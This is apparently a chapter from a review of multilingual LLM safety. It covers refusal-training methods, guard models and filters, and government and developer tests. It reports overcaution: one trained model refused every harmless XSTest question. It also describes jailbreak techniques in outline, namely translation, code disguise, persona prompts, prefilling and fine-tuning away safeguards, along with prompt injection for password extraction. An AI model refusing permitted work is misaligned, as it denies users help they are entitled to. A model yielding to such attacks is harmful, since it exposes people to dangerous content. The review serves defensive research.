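$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{English}}, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where x is the request in the weaker language, c is the instruction, and the divergence measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. Before rescaling, each weight w is the teacher's confidence multiplied by the probability that the student does not choose the teacher's preferred token. Suppose the teacher's confidence is 0.9 when it begins a refusal, and the student gives that first word a probability of 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a later word that the student predicts with probability 0.9, it falls to 0.09, so training concentrates on the points where the student would have gone wrong.

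Qin and colleagues tested the method on MultiJail. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B in four of the ten languages, using the version in which the student writes the practice replies:

| Language | In the new training data? | Before | Trained to imitate safe replies | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | yes | 11.4% | 11.1% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | yes | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
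| Javanese | no | 39.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | no | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% |

Ordinary imitation improved refusals only a little in Arabic, which was in the training data, but a lot in Javanese, which was not. A language's presence in the training data is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model will refuse in it. The Swahili result for self-distillation is the strongest evidence that the model already had most of what it needed to refuse, since the training data contained no Swahili requests.

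Qwen3 8B did worse in Swahili, where the attack success rate fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% with the version in which the teacher writes the replies. Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as successful attacks, and 57.1% of the replies were invalid, while only 6.7% were unsafe. In the other nine languages, the average rate fell from 13.5% to 3.9%.

The method requires accurate translations of the training requests and a model that already refuses well in English, because it can only transfer refusals that the model has.

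### Detecting harm where meaning matters more than language

LASA starts from a pattern in how models organise text. In the early and late layers of a multilingual model, activations group mainly by language. In the middle, they group more by meaning, so the balcony question in Welsh lies close to the same question in English and further from a Welsh question about bicycles. Yang and colleagues choose the layer where this difference is greatest:

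$$L^{*} = \underset{l}{\arg\max}\;\big(S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\big)$$

Each S is the silhouette score for grouping the activations by meaning or by language. In the seven models they examined, the chosen layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the model. They trained a small classifier at that layer to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then retrained the whole model to use the classifier's output when it replied.

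On Llama 3.1 8B, LASA lowered the average success rate across MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench from 24.7% to 2.8%. KTO, the preference-tuning method that LASA builds on, reached 4.4% alone, so most of the improvement did not need the classifier. The classifier made more difference on Qwen2.5 7B, where the MultiJail success rate in Swahili was 56% before training, 57% after KTO and 13% after LASA. Some of these successes may be invalid replies. Qin and colleagues found that Qwen models produce many invalid replies in Swahili, and Yang and colleagues cite the same scoring procedure.

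The choice of layer seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues put the classifier at the last layer of Llama 3.1, the average rate was 8.0%, worse than with no classifier. Translation quality made little difference, as three translation systems gave almost the same results.

They also measured how well the classifier recognised harm in Swahili, a language absent from its training, on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Its accuracy A rose with the model's score M on general exam questions in Swahili and then levelled off, following

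$$A = c\,(1 - a\,e^{-bM})$$

with constants a, b and c fitted to the data. The fit was very close (R² = 0.988), although a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a single family of models. The pattern agrees with the inference in *The Language Barrier* that safety training depends on what a model learned in pretraining. It also suggests that better general ability in a language would make safety training from other languages more useful there.

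Requests written in emoji test the same idea. When the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, LASA cut the success rate from 29% to 3%. When the meaning took several steps to work out, LASA cut the rate from 33% to 11%, while ORPO, another preference-tuning method, reached 4% without the classifier. Detecting harm at one middle layer appears to work less well when the model hasn't decoded the request by that layer.

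### Linking harm to refusal

LASA adds a new harm detector, whereas HARC uses the harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues had separated. Its researchers first measured how three jailbreaks change these signals in Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that give the model an unrestricted persona kept the harm signal high but suppressed the refusal signal. Prompts from PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harm signal but kept the refusal signal high. CodeAttack suppressed both, so the signals for its unfinished programs were much like those for harmless prompts.

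Harm signals reappeared while the model wrote its answer, strongly for the persona and PAIR prompts and moderately for CodeAttack. The CodeAttack result gives some evidence, missing from the earlier probing studies, about unfinished code. The model apparently missed most of the harm while reading the program, then detected some of it in its own reply.

HARC therefore trains both signals at both stages. For a harmful prompt, it adds the penalty

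$$\max(0,\, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where each p measures how closely the activations align with that direction, and m is the level they should reach. If m is 0.5 and a prompt has a harm value of 0.6 but a refusal value of 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all from the missing refusal signal. (These numbers are invented.) A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of a reply. For harmless prompts, the penalty pushes both signals down, and a further term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the originals.

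The researchers trained another copy on the same data with ordinary refusal examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new objective. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. PAP is an attack that uses persuasion, and the last column gives refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful:

| Training | PAIR | PAP | CodeAttack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
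| None | 47.0 | 65.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Refusal examples | 4.7 | 3.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| RepBend | 1.3 | 0.3 | 29.5 | 87.8 |
| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| HARC with preference tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

In the row for refusal examples, the learned refusals carried over well to reworded and persuasive requests but not to code, where the success rate rose. The success rate for code also rose on Qwen2.5 7B, from 41.7% to 50.5%. More refusal examples can therefore make a model much safer against one kind of disguise without helping against another.

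HARC reduced CodeAttack's success only modestly. The researchers attribute this to the training getting almost no signal from prompts whose activations are nearly at right angles to both directions. But the penalty is largest for such prompts, and it also falls fastest there as the activations change. A simpler explanation is that the training data apparently contained no prompts like CodeAttack's. Adding code examples to HARC's training would help test which explanation is right.

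Adding preference tuning to HARC closed most of the gap on Llama but was less reliable on Qwen2.5. There, CodeAttack's success rate fell from 34% with HARC alone to 19%, but the average across four attacks rose from 13.3% to 26.0%.

After training with RepBend, another method that changes activations, Qwen2.5 had an average attack success rate of only 1.9%, but it also refused every harmless question in XSTest.

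The researchers say tests against adapted attacks are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. They did retrain the model to comply, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC. Anyone who downloads the weights can do this, though an ordinary user can't.

### Training a model to reason before answering

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. This could help with unfamiliar input. If a model can work out that a Welsh question is about tomatoes and recall a rule against discussing them, it doesn't need training examples of refusals in Welsh.

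Evidence on how reasoning models handle unfamiliar phrasing is mixed. OpenAI's o1 models often noted the possible harm in past-tense requests and then answered them. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues showed that o3, a later reasoning model, refused one wording of a technical question and answered another. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee consistent refusals, but these results don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, which would require comparing versions of a model trained with and without it.

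For languages, the work on self-distillation offers a more controlled test of a related idea. Qin and colleagues changed what the teacher saw and measured the trained student's attack success rate on MultiJail, averaged over ten languages, and its accuracy on translated exam questions:

| Added to the teacher's input | Llama 3 8B: attacks | Llama 3 8B: exams | Qwen3 8B: attacks | Qwen3 8B: exams |
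|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 21.2% | 48.2% | 21.7% | 64.7% |
| English version of the request | 7.0% | 30.3% | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| Instruction to reason in English | 8.0% | 34.6% | 11.6% | 67.2% |
| Both | 2.0% | 48.2% | 10.0% | 66.8% |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.6% | 18.6% | 11.7% | 66.7% |

The instruction to reason improved safety on both models. On Llama, it worked best when the teacher could also read the request in English, perhaps because reasoning about a misunderstood question doesn't help much. Giving the teacher a refusal for it to copy protected less well against attacks than having it reason with the English request, and badly damaged Llama's general ability.

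English reasoning can make up for missing refusal examples, but it can't give a model the ability to write the answer in another language. In Swahili, the trained Qwen3 model wrote safe reasoning in English but often couldn't turn it into a valid reply. This experiment tests only part of deliberative alignment, because it instructed the model to reason in English and did not train it on a written set of rules.

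The prefilling test by Struppek and colleagues comes closest to an adapted attack on reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B lost nearly all its resistance when they made it skip its reasoning.

### Lost ability and unequal costs

Safety training can damage abilities unrelated to harm. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, imitating safe replies reduced Llama 3's accuracy on exam questions in several languages from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Self-distillation kept the score at 48.2%. LASA slightly raised the average score on general tests for both models in the comparison. But exam questions rarely look harmful, so these results do not show how often the retrained models refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics. Among self-distillation, LASA and HARC, only HARC's main results include a false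 refusal test.

An answer can also get worse without becoming a refusal. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared how much this happens in different languages. They took four large open models and versions of each with the refusal direction removed from the weights, the intervention that Arditi and colleagues had introduced. Both versions answered harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, and a judge model chose the more helpful answer. For language L, the cost of safety training is

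$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{judge prefers the version without the refusal direction})$$

with ties split evenly. At 50%, the two versions are equally helpful. The results for English and the average for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai were:

| Model | English | Other languages | Difference | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
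| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues say that the "cost" of safety training is consistently higher for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. This is true of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama 3.3 shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The word "cost" can also mislead, because in every language the judge preferred the original Gemma's answers to those of a version with the refusal direction removed, though by a smaller margin outside English. Removing that direction may have made the altered version worse in other ways, which would hide some of the quality lost to safety training.

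For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the difference between languages seems related to safety. With ordinary harmless instructions, it fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and nearly disappeared for Qwen2.5. On the questions closest to being harmful, false refusals explained most of the difference. Elsewhere, both versions usually answered, but the original tended to give fewer usable details, which a count of refusals would miss.

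Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 seems cheaper outside English because its safeguards often don't activate there, but their safety figures give this little support. Qwen3 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of MultiJail requests in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the five other languages, so its safeguards worked about as well in most of them.

They also ran a retraining experiment that did not involve removing the refusal direction. Starting from the base version of Qwen3 8B, they trained two models on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one on 20,000 more multilingual examples without safety content, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The loss of helpfulness from the safety examples was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, as one would expect if the effects of English safety data carry over only partly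 to other languages. But the two sets of extra examples differed in language as well as subject, so part of the result may come from the additional English rather than from the safety training.

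## Tests of deployed systems and their safeguards

Most people use a model through a product, such as a chat website or a coding tool. The company behind the product can add safeguards without retraining the model. It can put safety instructions in the system prompt, screen each request before the model reads it, and screen each reply before the user sees it.

### The model and the product around it

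Anthropic offers a single model as two products. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards include separate classifiers that detect risky requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the classifiers block a request, an older model answers it (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology).

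This arrangement can hide the main model's abilities. For the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos scored far above Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits. Fable scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept passing the work to Opus.

Safety tests have the same difficulty. If a product has a filter on each side of the model, the chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer is

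$$P(\text{request passes}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request passes}) \times P(\text{answer passes} \mid \text{harmful answer})$$

Suppose a company puts the tomato model between two such filters. With invented probabilities, a higher rate in Welsh could come about in two ways:

| | English | Welsh, weaker model | Welsh, weaker filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request passes the first filter | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
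| Model gives gardening advice | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Advice passes the second filter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Advice reaches the user | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Suppose a product gives harmful advice eight times as often in Welsh as in English, either because the model is weaker in Welsh or because the filters are. Testing only the whole product wouldn't show whether the company should retrain the model or repair the filters. Testing the model alone would reveal a weaker model but would miss weak filters. Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests of the model and the filters may also give the wrong rate for the product, because the requests that get past the filters may be the ones the model handles worst.

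In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says it is unclear whether weaker safety in languages other than English comes from models, classifiers or both. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the product separately. Outsiders often can't do this with commercial systems, so the low success rates that Marx and Dunaiski found for single translated requests could reflect good refusal training, good filters or both.

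### A government test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work and first released the report in June 2025. The test covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, without the filters a company might put around them. They appear in the report as Model A and Model B, with no indication of which is which.

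The English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. A response was acceptable if it was safe and relevant. A language model judged each response first, but if a human annotator disagreed, the annotator's verdict counted.

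On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, including high-resource languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but all stayed within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so language alone does not reliably predict how a model will behave.

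Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, especially outside English. For at least one model, only about half the responses in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable. But the 251 prompts came from a test of prompt injection, not of jailbreaking in the usual sense. In prompt injection, a user tries to override earlier instructions or obtain a password that the model should keep secret. A model that reveals a password might still refuse to help with a crime in the same language. Some of the weakness may also come from the test's format. The developer's instructions normally go in the system prompt, separate from the user's message, but the testers put both in one message. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that this made it less clear which instructions had priority.

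Privacy was an exception to the general pattern. English scored about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below it for Model B. This comparison is biased toward the other languages, since the best of several scores tends to be high partly by chance. Still, the result fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that English isn't always the safest language.

### Where the human and model judges disagreed

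The institutes also tested whether a language model could replace human annotators. The model disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6.7% and 8.9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, which included English and Swahili. The amount of text a language has on the web therefore doesn't predict how reliable the model will be at judging responses in that language.

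These disagreements are about as large as the safety gaps the test was meant to measure. If the judge had worked alone and its errors had mostly gone one way, Japanese could have looked much safer or less safe than it was.

Most often, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, the question was about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because its detail and tone encouraged the test. In several languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models gave a warning followed by partial instructions. A judge that gives too much weight to a response's opening would miss the kind of harm that Qi and colleagues produced by prefilling.

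Cultural differences also make judging harder. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which speakers may find impolite. A count of standard refusal phrases would therefore miss many refusals in these languages. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts written to test misuse were no longer valid in that setting.

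The test also had few annotators for most languages, and its main results come from one run per language, though repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. The Cantonese results cover only part of the prompt set. However, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in the responses, so inconsistent annotators can't explain most of the variation.

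### What Anthropic publishes about its own models

Developers usually report their own tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The comparison doesn't include low-resource languages such as Zulu and Yoruba, where other studies found the largest gaps.

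The overall rate also hides a large weakness on requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview gave a harmful response more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Separate figures for each language would show whether the model is similarly weak in any of them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, and that its harmless response rate was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The summary describes these results qualitatively and doesn't break them down by language.

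Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gives overall figures for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. With a nearly final version of the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website, 99.71% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless. The model refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. The tests included this system prompt but left out other safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

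In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the website's system prompt than with no system prompt through the API, which other companies use to connect their software to the model. The same model can therefore be less safe in another company's product. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic advises developers who use Haiku 5.5 through the API to add their own safeguards.

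Models that score high on safety in conversation can score lower when they use tools. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in a coding tool and about 82.6% when operating a computer. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in these settings less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, but it also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work (work that can serve defenders or attackers). The Opus tests didn't include the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

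Anthropic chose and ran all of these tests itself, so an independent group would have to repeat them in more languages before the results could count as strong evidence about multilingual safety.

### Filters that compare requests with known attacks

A safety classifier usually scores each request or reply and blocks those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company set its classifiers cautiously because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity, and that it expected them to keep blocking some harmless uses.

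Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a simple filter that needs no training in each language. An embedding model turns every prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, placing prompts with similar meanings close together even when they are in different languages. The filter compares each new prompt x with 13,811 unsafe English prompts, called the codebook C, and calculates

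$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)^{\top} c$$

where f(x) is the embedding of the new prompt and each c is the embedding of a stored one. All embeddings have length 1, so s is the cosine similarity to the closest stored prompt. The filter blocks x if s reaches a threshold τ.

Suppose the codebook contains "How do I grow tomatoes?" The Welsh translation might score 0.80, a question about growing the red fruit in ketchup 0.62, and a harmless question about peppers 0.65. A threshold of 0.70 would block the Welsh question and miss the one about ketchup. Lowering it to 0.60 would catch both, but would also block the question about peppers. (These scores are invented.)

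The researchers translated prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic and tested the filter on four collections. The last two columns give the share of unsafe prompts it caught when it could block at most 1% of safe ones:

| Collection | AUC: English | AUC: translated | Caught: English | Caught: translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the codebook | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
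| Another set of common attack templates | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Alanova and colleagues conclude that the filter transfers well to other languages for familiar templates and poorly for more varied requests. But on the two varied collections, JailbreakBench and Aegis, it already did badly in English. Translation barely changed the AUC on either, and slightly raised it on JailbreakBench. The main problem was therefore that many unsafe requests don't resemble the stored ones, whatever language they are in. The study didn't test low-resource languages, where the embeddings may be worse.

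The filter's effect on actual jailbreaks is less certain. Across three chat models, it reduced successful jailbreaks by an average of 96.2% on the first collection and 18.6% on the last. The filter caught about a fifth of the unsafe prompts in the first collection, so the 96.2% reduction is hard to explain unless those were nearly all the prompts that would have worked. The jailbreak test may have used a looser threshold, which would flag more prompts. In another part of the study, the filter caught 98% of the unsafe English prompts in the first collection, but it also blocked 80% of the safe ones.

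### Guard models in African languages

A guard model can read a whole conversation and apply written rules, so it doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guard models do this in ten African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu.

The test started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to expose unsafe behaviour. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages. The model under test had to decide whether the assistant had followed the rules.

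The researchers scored 15 models with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P, the precision, is the share of flagged conversations that really broke the rules, and R, the recall, is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the model flagged. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, F₁ is 0.72. These are some of the results, multiplied by 100:

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
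|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Nearly every model did worse when the conversation was in an African language. DeepSeek, a very large general-purpose model, scored highest when everything was in an African language, ahead of all the specialised guards. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that broad pretraining gives larger models some protection, though gpt-oss-safeguard 120B did worse than its smaller version. If a company uses a small guard to screen a much larger chat model, the chat model may handle languages that the guard can barely process. The product would then have the same problem of mismatched generalization.

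Translating the rules cut the score of gpt-oss-safeguard 120B by almost 30 points, so a company using that guard might do better to keep its rules in English. DynaGuard, however, improved when the rules were translated.

Machine translation probably explains some of the drop. The rules translated into Igbo had an average quality score of only 43%, and the researchers discarded every pair in which either the rules or the conversation scored below 70%. They chose that cut-off by having one native speaker in each of four languages review 20 examples. After filtering, only 39 test examples remained in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda, so their high error rates (44% and 42% when everything was translated) are uncertain.

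Llama Guard uses its own fixed categories of harm and can't adapt to new rules, so it may do well at the task its developers designed it for despite its low English score. PolyGuard and CultureGuard, which also have fixed categories, missed violations most often in English. None of the 15 models had trained on rules and conversations in African languages, and the test doesn't show how much such training would help.

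### Advice to developers

A July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum covers tests for help with mass-casualty weapons and advanced cyberattacks, but much of it applies to other harmful requests. It recommends that native speakers carry out adversarial tests in their own languages, working with experts on the relevant danger. It also advises evaluators to check a model judge separately in each language and culture before relying on it, and to report results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often the raters disagreed.

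Most existing benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and the Forum accepts that nobody can test all of them in depth. It suggests full tests of a model's capabilities in high-priority languages, which evaluators would choose by factors such as number of speakers, variety of scripts and the presence of likely attackers. It suggests basic tests for other languages and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than this, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers use.

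The Forum also wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If a web search in Swahili already provides the same information, an answer that breaks the rules may add little. Measuring uplift requires comparing the model's answers with the sources available in each language, which an attack success rate doesn't do.

This advice would fix several weaknesses in the studies of translated requests. But the brief gives no test results from the Forum's members, so it doesn't show how far companies follow the advice. It cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, but doesn't mention that English was the least safe language overall in their test. A company that put all its new effort into other languages could miss failures in English.

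### Evidence of real misuse

All of these results come from tests, which can't show how often people use rewording, code or translation to do harm. In a brief on how to design tests, the Frontier Model Forum points out that threat actors don't operate only in English, and it lists translation, code-switching and transliteration among the ways to attack a model. It supports this with experiments and names no case in which someone caused harm this way. The lack of named cases is weak evidence about how common they are, since the brief is about test design.

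Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This statement covers only the most serious failures of its cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't rule out milder failures or misuse in other areas.

Counts of blocked requests don't measure misuse either. In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. If they are, many of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless. To measure misuse, a company would have to find the harmful requests that succeeded, record the language and form of each, and learn what the user did with the answer, which the conversation often won't show.
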